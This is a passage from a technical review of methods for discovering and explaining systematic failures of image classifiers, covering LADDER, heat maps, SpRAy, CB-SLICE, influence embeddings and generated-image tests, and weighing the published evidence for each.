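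### LADDER: a language model proposes hypotheses

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) starts from a classifier's errors and uses a language model to form hypotheses about them. It translates the classifier's image embeddings into a space shared with text, then, for each class, averages the embeddings of correctly classified and misclassified images separately. It retrieves the 100 or 200 sentences from captions or radiology reports that best match the difference between the two averages. These sentences should describe what the correctly classified images have and the misclassified ones lack. GPT-4o reads them, without seeing any images, and suggests, for example, that the classifier does badly on collapsed lungs without a chest tube.

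LADDER tests each hypothesis by scoring how well every image matches sentences about the hypothesized property. It counts low-scoring images as lacking the property and reports them as an error slice if their error rate is at least 10 percentage points above that of the whole class. For pneumothorax, the classifier's accuracy was about 98% on images with chest tubes and 31% on images without them.

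This test is partly circular. The scores come from the classifier's own embedding, and the hypothesis comes from the difference between correctly and incorrectly classified images in that embedding. The test may therefore count an X-ray that the classifier handles badly as having no tube, even if one is visible. Elsewhere, Ghosh and colleagues report 60.3% accuracy on pneumothorax patients without tubes for the same type of network, presumably using labels for the tubes. The gap is probably real, as the radiologist's labels in the earlier chest-drain study suggest, but it is smaller than the 31% figure implies.

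Comparisons with other methods also conflict. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER has a higher precision-at-10 than Domino on all their datasets, with the largest advantage on medical images. In *GH-ESD*'s tests, Domino scored higher than LADDER on Waterbirds (1.00 to 0.86) and CelebA (0.90 to 0.85), but LADDER was ahead on a harder set of photographs with spurious cues.

LADDER can also work from technical records. On a mammogram classifier, it found gaps of 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and about 10 points between two storage formats that represent black and white in opposite ways. It tested these hypotheses with the recorded values, which avoids the circularity. Zech and colleagues found a similar reversal only by looking through their images.

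### Reports and records in a 2026 medical audit

*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* applies Domino's grouping step to combined embeddings of a chest X-ray, its written report and its technical record, rather than the image alone. To describe a slice, it looks for words that are more prominent in the reports and records of the errors than in those of correctly classified images from the same class. It then checks each word much as Bias-to-Text does, by testing whether it matches the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones.

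The researchers planted three blind spots: a correlation between pneumothorax labels and medical devices, a shortage of side views of enlarged hearts, and wrong labels on 30% of the abnormal frontal views. They repeated each experiment 100 times with small samples. The table shows precision-at-10, except in the last row, which gives the share of all errors that belonged to the blind spot.

| Embedding | Devices | Side views | Wrong labels |
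|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Image and record | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and record | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Record only | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| All errors, no grouping | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The record did well on side views because it includes the view. For wrong labels, grouping the errors by image alone did no better than treating them all as one group.

The most distinctive words accurately described the first two blind spots, with "tube" and "line" for the devices and "lateral" for the side views. The word for the third was "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so the word matched the right images, but the researchers had mislabeled frontal views in general. A hospital that took "portable" literally might inspect its machines instead of its labels.

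### Same errors, two explanations

The methods that rely on captions and tags use no information about the classifier except which images it got wrong. Suppose one classifier misses stop signs in snow at dusk because of the snow, and another misses them because of the dark. If both fail on the same photographs, Domino and Bias-to-Text will describe the two failures in the same words. LADDER uses the classifier's embedding, but its sentences come from captions and its hypotheses come from a language model that has never processed the images.

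Konforti and colleagues' main objection to these methods is that a description from a separate model is disconnected from the classifier's own calculations and may bring in the other model's biases. In their example, a network classifies the faces in CelebA as male or female. For one group of misclassified women, Bias-to-Text attributed the errors to "native" and Domino to "man".

"Man" nearly restates the error and may mean only that CLIP, like the network, places these women near men. "Native" is more troubling, because a developer who believed it might collect pictures of an ethnic group unrelated to the problem. This is one example from researchers proposing a rival method, and each method returned five keywords, so it does not show how often explanations conflict. But the two words cannot each be the whole cause, and the developer could not tell from either method's output which to doubt.

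### What the words leave out

A method that starts with tags cannot report a property it has no tag for, and it often lacks tags for relations between objects. The tags "bicycle", "person" and "partly hidden", for example, do not show that the person is blocking the view of the bicycle. *GH-ESD* uses whole sentences instead, and compares them with HiBug2's tags on programs that locate objects in photographs. Experts defined the real failure patterns, and a language model judged which descriptions matched them. Of GH-ESD's 102 sentences, 74% matched a real pattern, and together they covered 90% of the patterns. Of HiBug2's 3,666 tag combinations, 36% matched, and together they covered 71%.

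Even a tag in the vocabulary can be ambiguous. Using PRIME, Rezaei and colleagues found that a classifier recognised 82% of foxes but only 35% of those tagged "zoo" and "white". They note that "white" could refer to the fox or to something else in the picture.

Captions can express relations between objects, but only if the captioner mentions them. In an artificial test, one class always had a yellow box to the left of a red one. The captions included this detail, and LADDER found the pattern. But a caption for a photograph of a stop sign might mention the snow and leave out the fading light. Kim and colleagues warn that captioning programs trained on web pictures may describe medical and satellite images poorly. Radiologists' reports also leave things out, especially minor findings.

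Some image properties have no ready name. A classifier may respond to a scanner's faint noise pattern or a particular level of contrast, which neither a captioner nor a doctor would think to mention. The method will still return the best-matching phrase, but that phrase may describe something else the images share that doesn't cause the errors.

### Testing a description on new images

An auditor can test a description by collecting new images that fit it, and drop the description if the classifier's accuracy on them is normal. PRIME's results on apes show that some descriptions pass this test. The test would also expose a description like "native", if only because nobody could say which photographs to collect.

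The test can check whether a description is right only if someone chooses the images without relying on the tagging program. PRIME used the same program to tag its new images. If that program tends to write "black" for any ape in shadow, the classifier's accuracy will be low on the new images too, and the description will wrongly suggest that fur color is the problem. Testing the classifier on black apes picked out by a person who hasn't seen its answers would reveal the mistake.

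If a description passes the test, we know where the classifier fails but not why. Black apes hanging from branches may be hard to classify because they are small in the frame, look like dark shapes against a bright sky, or were rare in the training set. Accuracy on new photographs of them would be low in all three cases.

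## Tracing errors to features inside the classifier

An auditor who knows that a classifier does badly on images of black apes hanging from branches can look for the reason in the classifier's calculations. Auditors usually start with a heat map, which scores how much each pixel contributed to the prediction and shows the scores as colours over the image.

The simplest heat maps use gradients. For each pixel, they show how much the score for a label would change if that pixel's value changed slightly. SmoothGrad, which Scalpel-HS uses to make its heat maps, averages the gradients over several copies of the image with random noise added.

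Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. A network calculates in stages called layers, and each unit in a layer combines the outputs of units in the layer before. LRP starts with the final score and works backwards. If a unit has relevance R and received contributions z₁, z₂ and so on from the previous layer, the unit that contributed zⱼ gets

R × zⱼ ÷ (z₁ + z₂ + …).

For example, a unit with a relevance of 1.5 that received contributions of 4 and 2 from two units passes 1.0 back to the first and 0.5 to the second. A unit that contributed to several others receives the sum of its shares. Delzer and Bender explain that the final pixel scores add up to the network's original score.

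### Where a feature is and what it is

A heat map that highlights a white dog's body doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the fur's colour, the fur's texture or the dog's size, because all three are properties of the same pixels.

Delzer and Bender trained a network on photographs of smiling and unsmiling faces, adding a watermark to the bottom right corner of every one. The watermark was usually bold on the smiling faces and faint on the others. The network's heat maps clearly highlight the watermark, so an auditor would know to be suspicious. But the watermark's boldness was what helped the network, since every picture had a watermark. An auditor would have to compare many pictures to work out that boldness mattered.

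Features that cover the whole image are even harder to identify from a heat map. If a network uses both the background texture and a colour cast, their contributions fall on the same pixels, so the map cannot separate them. A heat map also cannot highlight something that is missing, such as the absent chest drain in an untreated patient's X-ray.

### Can heat maps reveal a cue that nobody suspects?

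Heat maps have exposed some spurious cues, such as the snow behind wolves in a 2016 example. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heat maps also work for someone who does not know what to look for.

The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a cue in one class of training images. The images were hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays, and photographs of dog breeds. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue.

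They then compared heat maps using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look. On their scale, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The table shows the range of scores across four heat-map methods when the cue was the tag. The "ideal" map highlights only the tag.

| Heat maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
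| Spurious network on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal network on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Spurious and normal networks on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The heat maps highlighted the tag for both the spurious and the normal networks. On the dog photographs, simple gradient maps were closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot conclude that the network relies on it.

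The last row represents an auditor who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heat maps would not alert this auditor. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, so the maps did differ between the two networks, but an auditor usually has no normal version of the network for comparison. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

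They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (would definitely not recommend for use) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. Besides heat maps, they tested lists of influential training images and a method called TCAV, which measures how much a named concept affects a class. A TCAV user supplies images with and without the concept. The method finds the direction in the embedding that separates the two sets, then checks whether moving an image's embedding in that direction raises the score for the class.

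The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who weren't warned, heat maps and TCAV lowered the median rating for spurious networks from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and only people who had both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the spurious networks. TCAV also gave fewer false alarms than heat maps, but it can only test concepts that someone thinks to supply.

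### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether heat maps contain evidence of a spurious cue that people miss. For each of three planted cues, they trained 100 networks that relied on the cue and 100 that did not, using simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate program, the detector, to tell the two kinds apart using heat maps from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60 networks.

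The detector was right at least 98% of the time on pictures of three-dimensional shapes and 72% to 83% of the time on flat shapes. It even beat chance on pictures that lacked the cue and came from classes unrelated to it, where the researchers could see no obvious sign of a problem.

This shows that the information exists, but not that an auditor could use it. The detector was trained on networks with the same planted cue as the test networks, and an auditor who does not suspect a cue cannot train such a detector.

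Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity scores that the earlier study used. In one of their tests, heat maps of pure noise had a similarity of 0.965 to the ideal maps. Scores like those for the hospital tag are therefore hard to interpret without a baseline, and the 200 participants' ratings are better evidence of how useful heat maps are to people.

### SpRAy: sorting many heat maps

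A classifier may rely on a spurious cue even if its heat map for one image looks sensible, because that image may not contain the cue. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts large numbers of heat maps so that people don't have to examine each one.

In the best-known example, a classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Heat maps that highlight that corner resemble each other more than they resemble maps that highlight a horse, so SpRAy can place them in a separate group. A person who looks at a few maps from each group can then see that the classifier sometimes relies on the tag and sometimes on the horse.

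SpRAy makes a heat map for every image, often reduces its size, and links it to the most similar other maps. A common choice for the strength of a link is

e^(−d² ÷ 2σ²),

where d is the distance between two maps and σ sets how quickly the strength falls with distance. SpRAy uses these links to give each map a short list of numbers, so that strongly linked maps lie close together, and then clusters them.

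SpRAy can also group images by the relevance scores of units in a deeper layer instead of those of pixels. Texture and colour cast overlap in the picture, but different units may respond to them, so SpRAy can sometimes separate images that the network classified by texture from those it classified by colour.

Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could identify which images contained a known cue. They used five classification tasks, and for four of them they built two datasets of 1,000 images each. In these datasets, the cue matched the class so closely that each group of exceptions had only 10 images. The fifth task, on ovarian follicles, had a natural cue and larger groups. The table shows what share of the images that SpRAy placed in the smaller groups belonged there.

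| Task | Cue | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 82% to 100% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 20% and 58%; no usable groups in the other dataset |
| Cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 73% and 82%; no usable groups for one class in one dataset |
| Growth stage of a follicle | Size of the follicle | 63% and 76% |
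| Blond hair or not | Sex | No usable groups in either dataset |

SpRAy worked well only when the cue was simple and obvious. Of the 30 faces it placed in one small group, only six belonged there. Sex is an especially difficult cue because it involves many features, such as beards, make-up and the shape of the chin, so the heat maps of two men may have little in common.

SpRAy also made errors outside the small groups. In one tissue dataset, 250 healthy samples came from each of two hospitals, but SpRAy's groups for these samples were only 71% and 65% correct.

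SpRAy sometimes grouped images by features the researchers had not planned to study. It separated out tissue images that had a black bar across them, and it grouped faces by background colour. Background colour may have matched hair colour by chance in these small datasets, in which case SpRAy had found a real cue, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

Even these results required a lot of human guidance. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the heat maps in two dimensions and drew the groups by hand. They also tried many settings, and they knew which cue they were looking for. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could get the same results.

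Retraining with the wrong groups can make a classifier worse. In the second tissue dataset, retraining to improve the worst group raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with the true groups, but lowered it to 38.6% with SpRAy's groups.

### CB-SLICE: a network that predicts concepts first

With heat maps, people have to name the features themselves. A concept bottleneck model is a network whose features have names from the start. Its first part estimates the probability that an image shows each concept on a fixed list, such as "medium size" or "black bill". Its second part calculates the label from these probabilities alone, so an auditor can change a concept's probability by hand and see how the label changes.

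Konforti and colleagues designed CB-SLICE to find and explain groups of errors in such networks. It uses only the validation images that the network misclassified. It first looks for concepts that strongly affect the label, giving concept i on each image the score

Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · D(y₀ ‖ y) + cᵢ · D(y₁ ‖ y).

Here cᵢ is the network's probability that the concept is present, and y is the set of probabilities it gives the labels. Setting the concept to absent changes these to y₀, and setting it to present changes them to y₁. D measures how much the probabilities change:

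D(p ‖ q) = Σ p ln(p ÷ q),

where the sum runs over the labels. It is zero if nothing changes.

Suppose the network gives "medium size" a probability of 0.7 and therefore treats it as present. It then gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.9 and "landbird" 0.1. Setting the concept to present changes nothing, since it already is. Setting it to absent lowers the probability of "waterbird" to 0.3, so D is 0.3 ln(0.3 ÷ 0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7 ÷ 0.1) = 1.03. The concept has a 0.3 probability of being absent, so its score is 0.3 × 1.03 = 0.31.

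CB-SLICE averages these scores over the misclassified images of each true class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts, ten per class in the experiments. It then groups the errors with a Gaussian mixture, using the network's outputs for these concepts. The method favours groups whose images share both true and predicted concepts, much as Domino favours shared true and predicted labels.

Finally, CB-SLICE chooses keywords for each group. It again changes one concept at a time, but now measures how much each change affects the probability that an image belongs to the group. The concepts with the largest effects become the keywords. The results also show whether the network predicted each keyword as present or absent, and whether that prediction was correct.

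### How well it finds planted blind spots

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on the same concept bottleneck models. For models whose two parts they trained together, the table gives precision-at-10 and the share of all images in the best-matching slices that belonged to the planted blind spots. "Best other" is the highest score among Domino, GEORGE, HiBug2, Spotlight and k-means.

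| Dataset | Precision-at-10, CB-SLICE | Best other | Share of whole slice, CB-SLICE | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| MetaShift | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| MNIST-Sum | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.56 |

CB-SLICE had the highest score every time, but some of its advantage comes from grouping only errors. By the reported accuracies, this Waterbirds network misclassified about 38 landbirds, 30 of them on water, and 57 waterbirds, 16 of them on land. Sorting the errors by true class alone would therefore give an average share of about 0.53, twice that of the best other method. CB-SLICE also had concept labels that included the planted cues, such as "lake" and "ocean".

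Its keywords can separate two kinds of failure. In one group of MNIST-Sum errors, the network got a concept wrong by reading the right-hand digit as 2 instead of 3. In another, it recognised two 1s correctly but added them wrongly, because pairs of 1s that were not red were rare in training. A developer might add more varied images of 3s to address the misread digits, and more pairs of 1s that are not red to address the wrong sums.

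### Waterbirds: the bird's size matters too

A water background does not always cause an error on Waterbirds, since the concept bottleneck models correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water. Reliance on the background is the usual explanation for errors on this dataset, but in one group of landbirds that the network labelled as waterbirds, CB-SLICE showed that it had also wrongly predicted "medium size".

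Size is a strong clue in this dataset. About 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" are waterbirds, although waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images. Among medium-sized birds in front of a lake, close to 100% are waterbirds. If the network detects medium size and a lake in an image of a landbird, those concepts therefore suggest that the bird is almost certainly a waterbird. For a similar group, Domino and Bias-to-Text named only backgrounds, such as "beach" and "ocean".

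The background still matters a lot, since the networks classified more than 99% of landbirds on land correctly. It may also have caused the mistake about size. The first part of the network computes every concept from the whole image, and most medium-sized birds in the training images appear on water, so the network could have learned to predict "medium size" partly from the water. CB-SLICE identifies which concept was wrong, but not what in the image caused the error.

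### Do the keywords explain the errors?

Konforti and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful than those from captions, because the concepts are part of the network's own calculation. The advantage is that no outside model is needed to interpret the result if switching off the concept "medium size" changes the label.

But CB-SLICE chooses keywords by their effect on whether an image belongs to a group, not by their effect on the wrong label. A concept can distinguish one group of errors from another without causing either. The earlier filtering step helps by removing concepts with little influence on the labels, but it considers all the errors in a class together. It also counts any change in the label probabilities, even if the change doesn't make the correct label more likely.

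The scores can also miss mistakes that the network makes with high confidence. In the example above, suppose the network had given "medium size" a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.7. Correcting the concept would change the label just as much, but its score would fall from 0.31 to 0.01. CB-SLICE uses the same weighting when it chooses keywords.

A direct test would be to correct the keywords in each group and count how many labels become right. The architecture makes this easy, but Konforti and colleagues support their claim with examples and do not report such a test.

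Even a faithful explanation of a concept bottleneck model may not apply to the classifier a company actually uses, because the two can make different errors. On MetaShift, an ordinary network recognised 68% of cats outdoors, while a concept bottleneck model trained end to end recognised only 38%.

The method also needs labels for every concept. The Waterbirds experiment used 112 concepts describing the birds and four describing the background. The MetaShift experiment had no such labels and used CLIP to create them, so it again depended on an outside model. Like the tagging methods, CB-SLICE cannot identify a feature that is missing from its list of concepts.

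### Sparse autoencoders: features without a fixed list

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express another network's internal numbers as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. It does not need a list of concepts or a special classifier. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most.

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, applied this technique to CLIP, which can classify images by comparing them with class names. They trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features, partly to help predict when CLIP would be wrong. On ImageNet, including images they had distorted or attacked, its predictions of whether CLIP was right had an AUROC of 0.81.

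They also compared the 1,000 features most often active in correct and incorrect classifications. When CLIP was right, 703 of these were specific to particular classes, compared with 586 when it misclassified ordinary, unaltered images. This difference does not identify a cause, since any image that is hard to recognise might activate fewer class-specific features. Many features are also hard to interpret. Among the 2,458 with the highest average activation, people found a consistent class-related concept in only 25.5%.

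In one example, CLIP labelled a truck as an automobile. When Ma and colleagues set the features associated with "automobile" to zero, the label changed to "truck". This shows that the features affected the label, but not which property of the picture activated them. Removing features that support a wrong label could change the label regardless of what caused the mistake. Ma and colleagues also do not report how often the technique works on other images.

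## Testing causes through training data and altered images

An auditor who suspects that snow makes a classifier miss stop signs can change the number of snowy photographs in the training data and retrain the classifier, which tests whether the error came from that data. The auditor can also remove the snow from a photograph that the classifier got wrong and run the classifier again, which tests whether the snow triggers the error. Both experiments are slow to do by hand, so researchers have looked for ways to approximate or automate them.

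### Estimating the effect of one training image

To find out which of 10,000 training images contributed to an error, an auditor could retrain the network 10,000 times, leaving out a different image each time. Influence functions estimate the results without retraining.

For an image z, let g(z) be the gradient of the loss, a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the loss on z would change if that weight increased. The influence of a training image z′ on a test image z is

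I(z′, z) = g(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z).

H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Leaving out one image barely moves the weights in directions where the loss curves sharply, but can move them much further in directions where it is nearly flat.

Suppose a network has only one weight. The gradient is −3 for the training image and 2 for the test image, and the curvature is 4. The influence is −3 × 2 ÷ 4 = −1.5. Dividing by the number of training images, say 1,000, gives an estimated change of −0.0015 in the test image's loss if the training image were left out. The loss would fall, so a negative influence means the training image harms the prediction, and a positive one means it helps.

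### InfEmbed: errors with the same influences

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, use influence to group errors. They call a slice coherent if its errors are "wrong for the same reason", whereas coherence usually means that the images share a property a person can name. They define the reason for a prediction as the influence of every training image on it, so two errors have the same reason if each training image helped or harmed both by a similar amount.

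With 10,000 training images, each list has 10,000 numbers. Their method, InfEmbed, shortens the lists before clustering:

1. It approximates H⁻¹ by a product of smaller tables, M λ⁻¹ Mᵀ, which keeps only 100 directions in the space of weights.
2. It gives each image an "influence embedding" of 100 numbers, μ(z) = λ^(−½) Mᵀ g(z). Multiplying the embeddings of a training image and a test image, number by number, and adding up the results gives the approximate influence.
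3. It groups the test images with k-means. Wang and colleagues prove that images with similar influence embeddings also have similar lists of influences.

The method is easiest to understand when it uses only the network's last layer and ignores the curvature. The similarity of two test images is then

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′],

where x is the classifier's ordinary embedding of an image, p its predicted probabilities, and y the true label written as ones and zeros. For two dogs that the classifier calls cats with 90% confidence, the first bracket is 1.62. For one of these dogs and a dog it labels correctly with 90% confidence, the bracket is 0.18. For one of them and a cat that it calls a dog with 90% confidence, it is −1.62. InfEmbed therefore tends to separate different kinds of error without a setting like Domino's γ.

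The formula also shows that, in this simple case, "the same reason" means similar embeddings, labels and predictions. Earlier methods also used these, but the full method can use more layers.

On Domino's benchmark of planted blind spots, InfEmbed had a higher precision-at-10 than Domino for every type of image:

| Images and cause of the blind spot | Domino | InfEmbed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, rare kind | 0.40 | 0.65 |
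| Photographs, spurious cue | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Photographs, wrong labels | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Medical, rare kind | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Medical, spurious cue | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Medical, wrong labels | 0.58 | 0.73 |

On SpotCheck's synthetic pictures, Wang and colleagues report that their method has a discovery rate of 0.91, compared with 0.85 for PlaneSpot. Its false discovery rate is 0.15, about twice PlaneSpot's 0.07. This comparison is less certain because the methods may not all have been tested on the same classifiers. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with only some of its features, yet their figures for Spotlight, Domino and Barlow are identical to those published with the original.

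### Harmful training images as explanations

InfEmbed can also list the training images that most hurt the model's performance on a slice, which Wang and colleagues call the slice's opponents. To find them, it adds up the influence embeddings of the images in the slice, then picks the training images with the most negative total influence on the slice.

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on a standard ImageNet network with 69% accuracy. Among 5,000 test images, it found 25 slices of at least 25 images on which the network's accuracy was 40% or less. One slice contained mostly sidewinder snakes, which the network often labelled as horned vipers. Its strongest opponents were training images of horned vipers. Another slice contained a mix of vine snakes and analog clocks. Its opponents came from various classes, but all showed a clock hand, which the researchers think the network confuses with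 a thin snake.

A grouping method that uses only appearance would probably not have put snakes and clocks together. But the clock-hand explanation is a person's guess from looking at pictures, much like the descriptions participants wrote for Domino's slices. Painting out the clock hands would be a simple way to test it.

In another experiment, the researchers planted the cue themselves. The network had to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, and every training image from the mid-puberty group had a hospital tag, a stripe or a blur. The test images had none of these. For each cue, the worst slice that InfEmbed found consisted of mid-puberty test images, and about 80% of its opponents were training images with the cue.

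We would expect this if those images had taught the network to rely on the cue. However, every mid-puberty training image had the cue, so the same 80% could reflect something else about that group. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the user has to infer which feature of the opponents caused the errors. Here, the user would have to notice the tag and realise that it mattered. In the earlier user study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw influential training images gave normal and spurious networks the same median rating.

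### Why influence is only an estimate

The formula assumes that training has brought the weights to a minimum of the loss and that leaving out an image would move them only slightly. Retraining a real network can move them much further, because the result also depends on the random starting weights and the order of the images.

InfEmbed adds approximations of its own. It reduces the curvature to 100 directions and estimates it from only part of the training data. For the ImageNet network, it used the weights of only two parts.

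A more basic problem is that a network can learn the same cue from many images. If 500 X-rays have a hospital tag, removing one leaves 499 from which the network can still learn the cue. Each image may therefore have little influence, even though the network would not have learned the cue if all 500 had been removed. Adding up the 500 influences only partly solves this, because the estimate becomes less reliable as the change to the training data grows.

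The benchmarks above test whether InfEmbed finds planted blind spots, which it could do even if its influence scores were inaccurate. A direct test of the scores would be to retrain the network without the opponents, or with their tags removed, and count how many errors disappear. Wang and colleagues do not include this test in their main experiments. Until someone runs it on a particular classifier, that classifier's opponents are best treated as suspected causes of its errors.

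### Generating pictures to test a description

The second kind of experiment changes the images and keeps the classifier fixed. *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal, 2022) automated this with an image generator and a captioning program. The system generates many pictures of, say, a fly, records how often the classifier gets them wrong, and then captions the misclassified pictures. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background.

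The system uses the caption to generate new pictures and measures the error rate again. If the rate goes up, the system tests each sentence of the caption separately and then tries dropping adjectives. These steps reduced the description of the fly to "it is on a flower".

The table gives results for a standard ImageNet network.

| Picture | Wrong label | Rate, plain request | Added detail | Rate with detail |
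|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | Green background | 0.0032% |
| Fly | Bee | 0.0014% | On a flower | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | Chain-link fence | 0.00047% | In a net | 1.73% |

A flower made the bee error about 500 times as common, but the error still occurred in fewer than one picture in 100. The search can also miss a stronger cue. When the researchers themselves asked for pictures of Persian cats walking in snow, the network labeled them "snow leopard" five times as often as with the green background.

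These comparisons are better than captions alone because the system tests each description on new pictures. But the generator may also make changes that nobody requested. Most web pictures of insects on flowers may show bees, so a generator trained on them could draw flies on flowers with rounder, more striped bodies, or even draw bees instead. Wiles and colleagues estimate that their generator draws the wrong object 1.45% of the time, more than the 0.72% of flies that the network classified as bees.

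They therefore repeated the test with other sources of images. In 30 pictures per request from a second generator, DALL·E 2, the number of flies labelled as bees rose from zero to nine when the request mentioned a flower. In 30 real photographs per Google search, the number rose only from zero to two. Even if flowers made no difference, both errors would fall among the flower photographs about a quarter of the time. For crayfish in nets, the number of fence labels on real photographs rose from zero to four, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

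Generated pictures can also be too easy to classify. The network misclassified 8% of the real flies in ImageNet's test set but only 0.48% of the generated ones. Generated pictures can also show cases in the wrong proportions. About 9% of the generated crayfish were blue, compared with roughly one in 10,000 real crayfish.

### PromptAttack: testing combinations

Wiles and colleagues start from the errors the classifier makes. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) introduce PromptAttack, which instead starts from a list of conditions the classifier should be able to handle. For photographs of minivans, the list covered viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.

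PromptAttack tested only 1,230 of these combinations, chosen so that every possible set of values for any three of the five features appeared at least once. For each of the 1,230, it generated 16 pictures and took the median of the classifier's scores, so that a few badly drawn pictures would not affect the result.

One of the worst requests was for a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. The network ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of the 1,000 resulting pictures as snowplows. Changing only one of these features from an ordinary minivan picture did not mislead it, so a test that varied features one at a time would have missed this blind spot. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowy forests and orange paint are more common in pictures of snowplows, and that a rear view hides the place where the plow would be.

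The pictures probably did show minivans rather than snowplows. A second network, VGG16, labelled 25% of them as snowplows, but a third, ConvNeXt-B, gave that label to only 1%. If a quarter of the pictures had shown snowplows, ConvNeXt-B would probably have given more of them that label.

The researchers also found 16 real photographs that fit the description. Each network labelled six to eight of them as snowplows, which supports the finding. But ConvNeXt-B, which had hardly ever made this mistake on generated pictures, still mislabelled six of the real ones. Generated pictures therefore seem to be a poor guide to how often a given network will fail on real ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues also warn that differences between generated and real images could bias the results.

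PromptAttack's results also depend on the image generator. Metzen and colleagues planted known weaknesses in a classifier and checked how high PromptAttack ranked them. It did much better with version 1.5 of the generator Stable Diffusion than with two newer versions, apparently because version 1.5 followed the requests more closely. Even so, CLIP classified only about 89% of version 1.5's pictures as matching the requested colour, background and type of car. If most pictures for a request show the wrong object, PromptAttack will report a blind spot that does not exist, and Metzen and colleagues say that only a person or some other reliable judge can catch this.

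### Editing one picture until the label changes

Two generated images of a minivan, one in snow and one in sunshine, differ in many details besides the weather. Editing a single image keeps most of those details fixed. DeGrave and colleagues did this by hand, swapping the markers on two chest X-rays. Newer methods automatically search for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch labels. The result is called a counterfactual.

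Delzer and Bender used Smooth Counterfactual Explorer, a method that changes a picture step by step towards the other label and uses an image generator to keep it realistic. Without the generator, the method could flip the label with faint noise that means nothing to a person. The method can also produce several edits of the same picture, each of which must change something new.

For the smile classifier with the watermark, one edit turned an unsmiling mouth into a smile, and another made the watermark bolder without changing the mouth. The second edit shows that the network responds to the watermark's boldness as well as its location, which the heat maps could not show.

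The generator can still change features nobody meant to alter. Delzer and Bender trained their generator on the same biased images as the classifier. If nearly all the blond people in those images are women, an edit that lightens a man's hair may also soften his jaw. The generator that Balakrishnan and colleagues used also made unintended changes, adding beards to men with longer hair.

Even a clean edit shows only that changing a feature can change the label, not that the feature caused the original mistake. Suppose a classifier calls a minivan a snowplow because of the snow, and adding a row of passenger windows corrects the label. The windows are good evidence for a minivan, but their absence may have had nothing to do with the error. Removing the snow, the suspected cause, is a more direct test than accepting any edit that changes the label.

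### Does a successful repair prove the diagnosis?

If an auditor adds pictures of a suspected weak spot to the training data and the errors go away, the diagnosis may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with HiBug2. Their bear classifier did badly on white, sitting teddy bears, so they trained it further on 20 new pictures of such bears.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
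|---|---|---|
| White and sitting | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| In error slices that share one of these tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| In error slices that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

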